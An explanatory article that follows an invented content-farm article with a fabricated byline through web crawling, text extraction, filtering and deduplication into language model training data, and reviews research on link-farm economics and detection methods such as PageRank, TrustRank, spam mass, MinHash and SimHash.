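# Content farms and false page metadata in language model training data

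## How a web page becomes training data

A large language model is a program that predicts text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building one, developers run a very large body of text (a corpus) through the model and repeatedly adjust it to better predict the next token, usually a word or part of a word. Most of the corpus comes from web pages, which people mostly wrote for purposes other than training models. A growing share of these writers wanted advertising money or a higher place in search results.

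Text from a content farm goes through the same software as an encyclopedia entry. The software discards parts of each page, which limits what a model can learn about who wrote the page and how far to trust it.

In this invented example, a site called Leafwise Daily publishes an article under the headline "How Often Should You Water a Snake Plant in Winter?" The line below reads "By Dr. Helen Marsh, updated November 3, 2026". Dr. Marsh does not exist, and the site's owner had a language model write the 900-word article in a few seconds, then published it without reading it. The article recommends a watering schedule that would rot the plant's roots.

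The owner runs forty such sites. Together they form a content farm, which is a site or group of sites under one owner that publishes large amounts of cheap text to earn advertising money or search rank. The article is generated filler, text that software produced mainly to fill a page, with little human input or checking. Some of the forty sites contain little except links to Leafwise Daily. Their pages form a link farm, which is meant to raise a target page's score in search engines that rank pages by the links they receive. Within a week, a rival farm copies the article and puts its own header and a different author's name on top. The copy is a near-duplicate, a page whose text is almost the same as another's.

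Page metadata is information about a text that comes with the page or its address, such as the headline, author, date, publisher and web address. Some of it is visible to readers, and the rest is in the page's HTML source for other programs to read, often in a block of JSON-LD, a standard format for listing facts about a page. The block on the Leafwise page also lists Dr. Marsh as the author, so the fabrication appears twice.

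### What the article costs and earns

Every figure in the following calculation is an assumption, chosen to be round. Suppose a freelance writer charges $20 for the article and advertisers pay $5 per thousand views. The owner breaks even when

views = 1,000 × cost per article ÷ income per thousand views,

which gives 4,000 views. If a language model does the writing for two cents, the answer is 4 views.

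The difference matters more across a whole site, because an owner cannot know in advance which articles will draw readers. Say that of 100 articles, one gets 20,000 views and the others get 50 each. The 24,950 views bring in about $125, or $1.25 per article. The owner loses about $1,875 if human writers produce the batch for $2,000, but makes about $123 if the text is generated for $2. With generated text, the owner can publish on every topic instead of guessing which ones will sell.

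An editor paid $30 an hour who spends ten minutes checking each article adds $5 to its cost, four times what the average article earns. On these assumptions, nobody who runs such a site for profit will pay to have the watering schedule corrected. This calculation leaves out hosting costs and the risk that a search engine or advertising network cuts the site off.

Advertisers pay for human visitors, so a crawler's visit earns the owner nothing. The article ends up in training data as a side effect.

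### The crawl

The crawler most likely belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived large parts of the public web since the late 2000s and gives the results away. Each crawl produces a snapshot, and the one from November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content. A new site does not have to wait long to be included. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited, in a snapshot of 2.14 billion pages.

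Few organizations can afford to crawl at this scale, so Common Crawl became the main raw source of open corpora. Filtered versions of it made up more than 80% of the training text of GPT-3 and the first Llama, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*. Both models are old, and the leading companies do not publish the makeup of their current training data. Some also run their own crawlers. But PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, which summarizes a 2025 investigation by The Atlantic, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the companies that train on the archive.

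Before fetching a page, the crawler checks the site's robots.txt, a file in which owners can tell crawlers to stay away. Leafwise Daily, like most sites, has no such rule. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 9.5% of the million most visited websites block Common Crawl's crawler. Their figures for news outlets are for OpenAI's crawler, which is blocked by 55.4% of outlets with a high rating for factual reporting and 3.7% of those with a low rating. If mainly careful publishers block crawlers, the crawled text should become less reliable overall. FineWeb, an open English corpus made from Common Crawl, may reflect this. The share of its tokens from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% in the first 2020 snapshot to 0.26% in a 2025 one, but two snapshots are not enough to tell whether blocking or other changes in the web caused the drop.

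The server answers the crawler's request with header lines and the page's HTML. Common Crawl stores this whole response in the WARC format, so the archive still has the Leafwise article's byline, JSON-LD block and advertising code, and the links to and from the sister sites. Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024) also describes two smaller versions: WAT files, which hold links and other metadata, and WET files, which hold plain text. In the August 2026 snapshot, the compressed WET files are about 7% of the size of the full records.

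Many captures contain no article. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026 and found usable text in 112.7 billion of 194.9 billion captures, or 58%. (A capture is one fetch of one page, so a page that the crawler revisits counts again.) They counted a capture as usable if the page loaded and software could recover at least 500 characters of main text from it. This rule removes login screens and bare menus, but it doesn't test quality, and a 900-word article is about ten times the minimum length. The team estimates that roughly a quarter of the pages that pass now contain text that a language model wrote or edited.

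### From HTML to plain text

Corpus builders want the article without the menu, cookie notice and advertisements, so they run an extractor over the HTML. FineWeb's builders use trafilatura, which uses rules to find the main text and falls back on other tools if the result is too short. Another extractor, Resiliparse, uses simpler rules and runs about eight times faster. The builders of older corpora such as C4 and Dolma instead used Common Crawl's WET files, which contain text already extracted from the pages.

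The choice of method affects which metadata gets through. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a project that compares ways of building training sets, shows the text each method produced from one page, a 1990 list of flea markets from The New York Times. The first four rows below describe that page. The last two give averages over a sample of 900,000 pages and the benchmark score of small models trained on each kind of text, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

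| | WET file | Resiliparse | trafilatura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | kept | dropped | dropped |
| Line with date and newspaper's name | kept | kept | dropped |
| The list of markets | kept | kept | kept |
| Site menus | kept | dropped | dropped |
| Average tokens per page | 2,824 | 1,329 | 1,179 |
| Benchmark score | 20.7 | 24.1 | 24.5 |

Builders who drop the menus get clearly better models, but the scores give them little reason to prefer one extractor over the other. A model trained on the trafilatura version still gets a list of markets with no date or publisher. The byline on the Leafwise page could well survive Resiliparse and disappear under trafilatura, as that date line did. One page is thin evidence for this, but it fits the averages. Resiliparse keeps about 10% more text, and Li and colleagues mention section titles and dates as part of the difference.

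The JSON-LD block is less likely to survive. Trafilatura can read the title, author and site name from such markup, but according to its *Python usage* page, the default output is plain text without metadata, so a builder has to request the author and date. The default output also omits link targets, and the pipeline in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) strips any web address that appears in the text. This step therefore removes the pattern of links between the forty sites, which would expose the farm, and anyone who wants that pattern must go back to the archive.

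FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, stores each page's exact address and crawl date in fields separate from the text. A researcher can look up where a document came from, but a model trains only on the text field unless somebody adds the address to it.

Extraction also influences whether the article reaches the corpus, because every later filter works on the extractor's output. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same pages through three extractors and then through identical filters. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one extractor, only 39% passed with more than one.

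### From plain text to tokens

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes its pipeline in unusual detail, so this section follows the article through it. The pipeline first removes adult sites using a list of blocked addresses. A program then identifies the language of each text, and only text it confidently labels as English is kept, which *FineWeb2* (2025) puts at about 40% of documents. The next filters apply rules about form, such as repeated lines and odd word counts. Generated filler should pass these easily because it is written in complete, punctuated sentences. About 36 trillion tokens were left after these steps.

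Duplicate removal cut that to 20 trillion tokens. The software groups documents whose text nearly matches and keeps one from each group at random. If the rival farm's copy is in the same group, the surviving version has an even chance of carrying the other invented author. Penedo and colleagues run this step on each snapshot separately, so if the article stays online, it can enter the corpus again from later crawls. Further rules reduced FineWeb to its final 15 trillion tokens. Its builders mask e-mail and IP addresses in the public release, which would remove a contact address for Dr. Marsh but not the name.

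Many builders add a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document. The DataComp-LM team trained theirs to prefer text that resembles answers to instructions or popular answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They kept the top-scoring tenth of the text that remained after the earlier steps. Together, all the steps reduced the pool from 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion, less than 2%. Leafwise Daily might score well even when its answers are wrong, because short, clear answers to household questions resemble the training examples and the classifier wasn't trained to judge whether an answer is right.

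The last step is to mix sources. *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) describes how builders give each source, such as web pages, books or scientific papers, a weight that sets how often training draws on it. If the web's weight is w, the training run is T tokens long and the web corpus holds N tokens, a given web document appears wT/N times on average. Assuming w is 70%, T is 10 trillion and N is 15 trillion, the Leafwise article appears 0.47 times on average. If five near-duplicates get past the earlier steps, the expected count for that text rises to 2.3. A farm's influence on a model therefore depends much more on how many versions of its text get through than on whether any single page does.

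Software then cuts the article into some 1,200 tokens, and training begins. For each position t the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the model to reduce

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next. The sum is small when the model gave high probability to the real text. It has no term for truth or for source, so the tokens of a wrong watering schedule count as much as those of a right one. If the byline survived extraction, the adjustment makes "Marsh" more likely after "By Dr. Helen", and confident plant advice more likely after a byline of that shape. If it did not, the advice stands there with no author, in the same form as advice from a botanical garden whose byline an extractor also dropped.

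One such article will hardly matter among trillions of tokens, but content farms publish them by the million. This raises several questions. How do these pages affect a model's knowledge of facts when false statements appear in many slightly different copies? What can a model learn about credibility and authorship from text whose bylines are often missing and sometimes invented? Which methods remove such pages from a corpus of this size without also removing too much good writing?

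## Link farms and the methods that detect them

The link farm around Leafwise Daily exists because search engines treat links to a page as evidence that the page is important. The best-known method of scoring pages by their links is PageRank, which Google's founders and two colleagues described in 1998. Search engines combine PageRank with other signals, but most research on link farms assumes that the farm is trying to raise a page's PageRank.

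PageRank describes a surfer who clicks at random. At each step the surfer follows a random link on the current page with probability c, called the damping factor, and otherwise jumps to a random page somewhere on the web. Researchers usually set c to 0.85. On a web of N pages, the score of page i is

$$p_i = c \sum_{j \to i} \frac{p_j}{\text{out}(j)} + \frac{1-c}{N},$$

where the sum runs over the pages j that link to i, and out(j) is the number of links on page j. If every page has at least one link, the scores add up to 1, and each score is the share of steps that the surfer spends on that page in the long run. An average page then scores 1/N. A page that nobody links to has only the second term, 0.15/N.

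That second term makes link farms possible, because every new page starts with a score of 0.15/N and the page's owner can direct that score to other pages by linking to them.

### What a farm adds to a page's score

*Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) works out the best way to arrange a link farm. The farm has one target page and k boosting pages, which exist only to raise the target's score. Each boosting page links only to the target, and the target links back to all of them. Some pages outside the farm may also link to the target, and L is the total score they pass to it through those links. For example, an outside page with score s and ten links contributes s/10 to L.

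The boosting pages are all in the same position and share one score, b. The target splits its own score p evenly among its k links, so

$$b = \frac{cp}{k} + \frac{1-c}{N}.$$

The target collects everything from the boosting pages, plus L:

$$p = c(L + kb) + \frac{1-c}{N}.$$

Putting the first equation into the second gives p = cL + c²p + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N, and solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{cL + (1-c)(ck+1)/N}{1-c^2}.$$

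With c = 0.85, k = 1,000 and no outside links, the target scores about 460/N, which is 460 times the score of the average page and about 3,000 times that of a page nobody links to. The target's links back to the boosting pages account for much of this, because a surfer who follows one lands on a page whose only link returns to the target. Without these links back, the c²p term disappears and the target scores only 128/N.

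Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target page a higher score, assuming that the owner can't change how much score comes in from outside. The boosting pages must link only to the target, but the target can link to one boosting page or to all of them.

Each extra boosting page adds about 0.46/N, so an owner can raise a page's rank by publishing more of them. At the two cents per article assumed earlier, the text for 1,000 boosting pages costs $20, although domain names and hosting cost extra. A good outside link can replace many boosting pages, because L adds as much to the page's score as LN/(1 − c) of them. One link from a page that scores 100/N and has ten links adds as much as 67 boosting pages, which partly explains why people pay for links.

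Farm owners can also gain by cooperating. Suppose two of them have 1,000 boosting pages each, and the two targets link only to each other instead of back to their boosting pages. Each target's score rises from 460/N to 851/N. The total score of all the pages stays the same, but the targets gain the score that the boosting pages got from their links, which was more than half of the total before the alliance. For ten farms with between 1,000 and 10,000 boosting pages, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina calculated that every target gains if all ten link to one another, but that the largest farm does worse than it would alone if each target links only to the next one in a ring.

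A crawler that finds the target through a single outside link can also follow the links back to every boosting page. This matters more for training data than the links' effect on the farm's score, because the arrangement that gives a lone farm its best score also lets a crawler reach all of its filler text.

### Looking for the shape of a farm

Software builds most large link farms and tends to leave regular patterns. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe work by Dennis Fetterly and colleagues, who counted how many pages had each number of incoming or outgoing links. These counts normally follow a smooth curve. When far more pages than the curve predicted had the same number of links, the vast majority of those pages were spam from large farms.

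Another clue is how much a group of pages amplifies the score it receives from other pages. When targets link to each other, their combined score is roughly 1/(1 − c) times that incoming score, where c is the damping factor, or 6.7 times at the usual c of 0.85. A program can search the web for groups with a ratio that high.

Link farm owners can evade both clues without much difficulty. They can vary the number of links per page and lose only a little score. High amplification also occurs among bloggers who often cite each other, so it can at most suggest which groups a person should look at.

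### Starting from pages that a person has checked

TrustRank, introduced in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004), relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. It modifies PageRank so that the surfer's random jumps lead only to a small set of good pages, called seeds, that people have checked by hand. With S seeds, each seed gets a score of (1 − c)/S from the jump and every other page gets nothing.

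This removes the 0.15/N that every page receives regardless of its links, which farms depend on. A farm that no outside page links to has a trust score of zero, however many pages it contains. Trust also decreases with distance from the seeds, because each step multiplies it by c and each page divides its trust among its links.

Since checking seeds takes a lot of work, the seeds should lead to as much of the web as possible. To find candidates, Gyöngyi and colleagues reversed every link and computed PageRank on the result. This "inverse PageRank" is high for pages from which a surfer can quickly reach many others. They ran it on the August 2003 index of the search engine AltaVista, after grouping several billion pages into 31 million sites.

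The top of the list was full of spam because spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large public catalog of websites, and the copies linked to a great many places. The team took the top 25,000 sites and kept the roughly 7,900 that appeared in a major web directory. They checked the first 1,250 of these by hand and accepted 178 as seeds. A seed had to be free of spam. It also had to be run by an identifiable institution, such as a university, a government body or a company, because such sites are less likely to start hosting spam later.

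For the evaluation, Gyöngyi and his colleagues sorted all 31 million sites by PageRank and cut the list into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total PageRank. The first group had 86 sites and the last had 5 million. They drew 50 sites from each group, and Gyöngyi judged all 1,000 by hand, which took weeks. Of these, 252 were dead, empty or otherwise unusable. Of the remaining 748, 613 were good and 135 were spam.

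Ordinary PageRank did a poor job of separating spam from good sites in this sample. Almost 20% of the usable sites in its second group were spam, as were half of those in its ninth and tenth groups. When the team sorted the sites by TrustRank into groups of the same sizes, the top five groups contained almost no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell by seven groups on average, while most good sites stayed about where they were.

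TrustRank helped much less lower down the list. If a search engine had accepted only the top ten groups, 86% of the accepted sample sites would have been good, compared with 82% of the whole sample. It would also have rejected 45% of the good sites. One of the method's inventors was the only judge of the sites, which is a weakness, but the difference at the top of the list is too large for a few doubtful labels to explain.

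TrustRank is weaker among low-ranked sites because many of them have no incoming links. About 13.2 million of the 31 million sites had none, so unless they were seeds, their trust scores were zero whether they were good or bad. A search engine can tolerate this, since such sites rank low anyway. A corpus builder who used TrustRank as a filter would discard them all, including any with careful pages on snake plants. *Topical TrustRank*, a follow-up from 2006, also found that TrustRank scores favor larger communities on the web.

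Comparing the two scores is a better way to find farms than looking for low trust. A farm's target has a high PageRank, of which little comes from good pages. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina measured this as

$$\text{relative spam mass} = \frac{p - \tilde{p}}{p},$$

where p is ordinary PageRank and p̃ is the score that remains when the random jump leads only to known good pages. For a farm without outside links the ratio is 1. On the same AltaVista index, the measure singled out about 25,000 sites, of which around 95% really were targets of very large farms. That figure does not tell us how many smaller farms it missed.

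### Starting from spam

Good pages rarely link to spam, so a page that does is suspicious. Vijay Krishnan and Rashmi Raj proposed Anti-Trust Rank in the proceedings of the AIRWeb workshop, *Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2006). The method starts from known spam pages and spreads distrust backward, from each page to the pages that link to it.

Krishnan and Raj tested Anti-Trust Rank on 18.5 million pages. That was too many to label by hand, so they counted a page as spam if a simple automatic rule flagged it. The rule flagged 52,285 pages, or 0.28%. They seeded Anti-Trust Rank with the 40 flagged pages that had the highest PageRank. For comparison, they seeded TrustRank with 40 unflagged pages and counted the pages with the least trust as its spam predictions. They confirmed both sets of seeds by hand.

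Anti-Trust Rank was usually much more accurate than TrustRank, and it improved further with 80 and then 120 seeds. The spam pages it found had, on average, more than six times the PageRank of those TrustRank found, so searchers were more likely to encounter them.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to TrustRank, which can help identify good pages near its seeds but provides little information about pages far away. The automatic rule may also have favored Anti-Trust Rank. If the rule recognizes one style of spam, and pages in that style tend to link to each other, then starting from flagged pages will lead to more flagged pages. TrustRank is still useful for picking out sites that are probably good, and Anti-Trust Rank for extending a list of known spam sites.

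### Links and text together

Better tests needed human labels. For another paper in the AIRWeb proceedings, Luca Becchetti, Carlos Castillo and colleagues examined hosts from a 2002 crawl of British websites, which held 18.5 million pages on 98,452 hosts. A host is roughly one website, such as everything under a single www address. They labeled 5,344 of the hosts, with 840 marked as spam, 4,333 as normal and 171 as borderline.

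The team then trained classifiers on measurements of the links around each host. A classifier that used little more than the number of links in and out caught 73–74% of the spam hosts and wrongly flagged 2–3% of the normal ones. Adding PageRank and TrustRank raised detection only to 77%. A classifier that used all the measurements caught 80.4% of the spam hosts and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the normal ones.

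With these error rates, a larger share of the flagged hosts would be false positives on the open web, because the team deliberately sampled hosts that were likely to be spam, including ones with long names or words like "casino" and "mortgage" in them. If 2% of all hosts were spam and the error rates stayed the same, then out of 10,000 hosts the classifier would correctly flag 161 and wrongly flag 108, so four in ten of the hosts it removed would not be spam.

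Becchetti and colleagues argued that link analysis and text analysis should be used together, because each catches spam that the other misses. An earlier text classifier, which used features such as title length and how well the page compresses, had detected 82–86% of keyword-stuffed spam pages. But a spammer can copy a whole legitimate website and change a few links on each page. The text then passes every test, so only link analysis can detect the spam. Other farms have links that look statistically normal, and text analysis can help detect those.

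Generated filler probably shifts this balance toward link features. Features like compressibility help detect pages that repeat the same phrases, but an article like the one on Leafwise Daily doesn't repeat them. The links should be harder to disguise, since changing them lowers the score the farm was built to raise.

### Bought links

All trust-based methods depend on good sites rarely linking to bad ones. Spammers have many ways to get such links. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (Farooq, 2019) lists comments on blogs and message boards, entries in poorly moderated directories, and expired domains that other sites still link to. Another is the honey pot, a set of useful pages that attracts honest links and contains hidden links to the spammer's target.

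A more direct method is to buy a link from a trusted site, which passes on trust just as a recommendation would. The farm then multiplies that trust through the same loop that inflates PageRank. Without the random jump, the formula for the target's trust reduces to cL/(1 − c²), where L is the trust that arrives from outside. At the usual damping factor this is about 3.1 times L, while an ordinary page with the same incoming link and no links back would get 0.85 times L.

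A recent case shows what the selling side can look like now that text costs almost nothing to produce. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) searched Common Crawl and Bing results for websites whose text is mostly machine-written, and found a group of 32 that look identical. Each is a blog of generic informational articles on a single theme, such as jewelry, lifestyle or science. None carries advertisements or affiliate links, so unlike Leafwise Daily, they earn nothing from visitors. But all 32 link to sites in SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay to boost their search rank.

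The articles seem to be there to make the links look ordinary, as a link in an article about gemstones does, since a page with nothing but links is easy to recognize. The linking pattern also differs from the one that gives a single target the highest score, because a site with paying customers has to link to many places.

He and Govindan found the group by comparing the software behind the sites rather than their links. These 32 sites had the same unusual combination of software, including three identical identifiers for database queries, which means that they share source code. Anti-Trust Rank could in principle have found them too, by following links backward from SAPE's customers. But somebody would first have to label those customers as spam, and some may be ordinary businesses that paid for better rankings.

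The purpose of these sites makes little difference to a language model, because the extractor drops the link targets and leaves only a plausible article on jewelry.

### PageRank as a filter for training data

Builders could use link scores to choose training text if well-linked pages were also better to learn from. In DataComp-LM, Li and colleagues tested this with PageRank scores from Common Crawl's graph of links between hosts. They took web text that had already passed basic filters, kept the fifth with the highest scores, and trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 28.8 billion tokens. The table compares this method with other ways of selecting from the same kind of text, using the benchmark score from the extractor comparison above. The "small model" in two of the rows was trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers.

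| Selection method | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Top fifth by PageRank | 26.1 |
| Removing pages with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| Classifier that uses a numerical summary of each text | 27.2 |
| No further selection | 27.5 |
| Asking a language model whether the page is suitable | 28.6 |
| Keeping text that a small model finds easy to predict | 29.0 |
| Keeping text on which a small model is most confident | 29.2 |
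| Classifier that prefers instruction answers and simple explanations | 30.2 |

Selecting pages by PageRank scored lowest, below no selection at all. In a fuller version of the experiment, the team trained a separate model on each fifth of the pages whose hosts appear in the link graph. The scores ranged from 26.1 to 27.3, with no clear trend from most to least linked, and a model trained on a random sample from all five fifths scored 27.8. The team could not repeat the runs enough times to measure chance variation, so differences of a point may be due to chance. The four-point gap between PageRank and the best classifier is less likely to be.

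One likely reason is that every page on a host gets the same score, whether it is a long article or a list of products. Restricting the corpus to similarly popular hosts may also reduce its variety, which would explain why each fifth did worse than the mixture.

The experiment is good evidence against choosing training pages by popularity, but much weaker evidence on whether links can be used to remove spam. PageRank is the score that link farms are built to inflate, and Li and colleagues did not report a test of TrustRank or spam mass. Their benchmarks also cover general knowledge and reasoning, so a model could score well and still give wrong advice about snake plants. A direct test would be to remove hosts with high spam mass, train a model on the remaining pages, and ask it about the subjects farms write about most. The host graph for such a test already exists, and TrustRank needed only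 178 seeds for 31 million sites.

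## Scraped copies and duplicate removal

A corpus builder without link data can still search the text for copies. The rival farm that took the Leafwise article used a scraper, a program that collects text from other sites and republishes it. Much other copying is legitimate. News agencies sell one story to many newspapers (syndication), and organizations run mirrors, which are copies of a site on other servers. Templates also produce near-duplicates, as when a travel site prints the same paragraph thousands of times with a different airport each time.

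### How much of the web is duplicated

In 1997 Andrei Broder and colleagues found that about a third of 30 million web pages were near-duplicates of other pages. Fetterly, Manasse and Najork (2004), in *On the Evolution of Clusters of Near-Duplicate Web Pages*, extended this work to 150 million pages, crawled weekly for 11 weeks. Keeping one page from each group of near-duplicates would have removed 29.2% of the first week's pages, or 22.2% if only pages more than 99% similar were grouped. Pages that were near-duplicates one week were very likely to still be near-duplicates ten weeks later.

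Some of the largest groups had very different causes:

| Pages in group | Host names | Machines | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 921,374 | 6,286 | 3 | Pornography |
| 315,788 | 335 | at least 199 | Download pages from Tucows, a software directory |
| 201,869 | 15 | 15 | Storefronts of a health food retailer |
| 118,530 | 4 | 2 | Directory of car sites |
| 92,629 | 43,906 | at least 31,422 | Only the title "Untitled document" |

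The storefronts differ only in the name of the franchisee, so a search engine loses little by indexing only one of them. The Tucows pages also differ only in a name, but searchers need that name because it identifies the program to download.

Later corpora contained many copies even after their builders had tried to remove them. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found that 3% of the documents in C4 and 14% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles, were near-duplicates. Many of the RealNews copies were syndicated stories with slightly different formatting. In C4, much of the duplicated text was computer-generated, and one garbled 61-word sentence about wedding design appeared 61,036 times.

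The share of duplicates also rises with corpus size, because a larger sample is more likely to include both copies of a page. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) measured this in DCLM-baseline, the filtered corpus from the DataComp-LM project. A version made from a small part of the crawl contained 33% near-duplicates, while one made from 20 times as many crawl files contained 83%.

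### Shingles and MinHash

The simplest way to find copies is to run each text through a hash function, which turns it into a number. Identical texts give the same number, but changing a single character gives a different one, so the rival farm's new header is enough to hide its copy.

Broder's method instead compares shingles, which are overlapping runs of, say, five words. If A and B are the sets of shingles on two pages, their Jaccard similarity is

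$$s = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The 900-word Leafwise article has 896 five-word shingles, assuming none repeats. If the rival adds a 50-word header, its page has 946 shingles, including all 896 from the original, so s is about 0.95.

A billion pages form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, too many to compare directly. MinHash reduces the computation needed for each comparison. A program applies a hash function to every shingle on a page and keeps only the smallest result. Two pages get the same smallest result when the shingle with the smallest hash across both pages appears on both, which happens with probability s. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each page a short list of numbers, and the share of positions where two lists match estimates s.

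Banding avoids comparing most pairs at all. The program cuts each list into b bands of r numbers and looks up pages that have an identical band. All r numbers in a band agree with probability s^r, so a given band fails to match with probability 1 − s^r, and all b bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The program therefore detects a pair with probability

$$1 - (1 - s^r)^b.$$

FineWeb uses 14 bands of 8 hashes. At a similarity of 0.75, a given band matches with probability 0.75⁸, or about 0.10. The chance that at least one of the 14 bands matches is 1 − 0.90¹⁴, or about 77%. The table compares this setting with the one used for RefinedWeb, which has 450 bands of 20 hashes.

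| Similarity | FineWeb setting | RefinedWeb setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | almost 100% |

RefinedWeb's setting separates similar from dissimilar pages more sharply, but it needs 9,000 hashes per page instead of 112. Penedo and colleagues judged that the reduced computation with 112 hashes justified the extra errors near the threshold. They also group pages by chains of matches, so two pages that don't match each other can land in the same group if each matches a third.

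A second check can remove false matches. Lee and her colleagues measured how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn one text into the other, and accepted a match only if the edit similarity was above 0.8. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar check after MinHash. Its pipeline then keeps one document based on source priority and quality, while FineWeb keeps one at random. Such a rule could favor a botanical garden's article over a scraper's copy if the builder has ranked the two sources correctly.

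### SimHash

Moses Charikar's SimHash reduces a page to a fingerprint, typically 64 bits long. A program hashes each word or shingle to 64 bits and keeps a running total for each bit position. It adds the word's or shingle's weight to the total if the bit is 1 and subtracts it if the bit is 0. The fingerprint gets a 1 wherever the final total is positive and a 0 elsewhere. Changing a few words moves the totals only slightly, so most bits stay the same.

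Manku, Jain and Das Sarma, in *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling*, showed that comparing fingerprints works for a collection of 8 billion pages if the program treats pages whose fingerprints differ in at most three bits as near-duplicates. The program doesn't have to compare every fingerprint with every other. If it cuts each fingerprint into four blocks, any two that differ in at most three bits must match exactly in at least one block.

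In *Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages*, Henzinger compared SimHash with shingling on 1.6 billion pages. Both were precise for pairs on different sites, and SimHash found more of them. Neither worked well for pairs on the same site, perhaps because pages there share a template and differ only in the few words that matter, as the Tucows pages do. Scraped copies of an article are usually on different sites, where both methods work better.

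### Copies that escape

Light rewriting defeats these methods. Suppose the rival replaces every twentieth word of the Leafwise article with a synonym. Each replacement changes the five shingles that contain the word, so 45 replacements remove about 225 shingles and add as many. The similarity falls to 0.60, and FineWeb's setting catches the pair only 21% of the time. If the rival replaces every tenth word, the similarity falls to 0.33 and the chance of catching the pair to 0.2%. A language model can rewrite the whole article for a cent or two.

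A translation, which software can also produce cheaply, shares almost no shingles with its original. Whether it counts as a duplicate may depend on the model. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 English documents and compared how training on each document and on its translations would adjust a model. In weak models, the adjustments from a document and its translation were often no more alike than those from two unrelated documents. The adjustments from a document and its translation were more alike in more capable models, so a stronger model gets less new information from the translation.

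Builders can look for texts with similar meaning by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) describes one such method, SemDeDup, which groups embeddings into clusters and removes documents whose embeddings are very close to another in the same cluster. *CuraWeb* (2026) requires evidence from several matches before it counts a document as a duplicate, to limit false positives. Even so, an article that recommends watering every three weeks may have nearly the same embedding as one that recommends every three days. In the DataComp-LM comparison of selection methods, removing pages with similar meaning brought no improvement.

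Duplicate removal also misses short copied passages, because they add little to the similarity between whole pages. If two unrelated 900-word articles share a 100-word passage, their similarity is only about 0.06. *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, 2005) describes German spam pages that software had assembled from a large collection of well-formed sentences. Such a page can consist entirely of copied sentences without being a near-duplicate of any other page.

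Lee and colleagues used a suffix array to find passages like these. A program joins all the documents into one long text and sorts every starting point in it alphabetically by the text that follows. This places repeated passages next to each other, so the program can remove any that are at least 50 tokens long. In C4, such passages made up 7% of the tokens, although only 3% of the documents were near-duplicates.

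Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much repetition remains after MinHash in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They split a corpus into lines, merged the shortest ones, and treated all numbers as the same. About 46% of the text still appeared more than once, and 11% appeared more than 20 times. The most frequent passages were mainly menus, advertisements, copyright notices and other template text, while the less frequent ones included quotations and ordinary paragraphs.

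Removing repeated passages can also remove the credit line from an article. Lee and colleagues warn that attribution text often recurs across documents, so a model trained on deduplicated data may learn the content without its source. A newspaper's standard credit line is much more likely to be removed than an invented byline that appears only once.

### What repeated text does to a model

Lee's team trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on the original C4 and two on deduplicated versions. They generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt and measured the share of tokens that belonged to a 50-token passage copied exactly from the training data. After one pass through the data, the share was 1.93% for the original corpus, 0.19% after removing near-duplicate documents and 0.14% after removing repeated passages. The models trained on the deduplicated versions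 predicted new text about as well as the model trained on the original, and sometimes better.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) also tested the same models for text they could reproduce. For sequences that had appeared fewer than 35 times in the original corpus, removing repeated passages cut the share memorized from 3.6% to 1.2%. Sequences that had appeared at least 408 times were still much easier to extract, probably because duplicate removal had missed some copies.

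Repeated text can also make a model worse overall. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In one set of runs, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% came from repeating a small set of text. The team varied the size of this set and therefore the number of repeats. When a set equal to 0.1% of the training data appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as one half its size.

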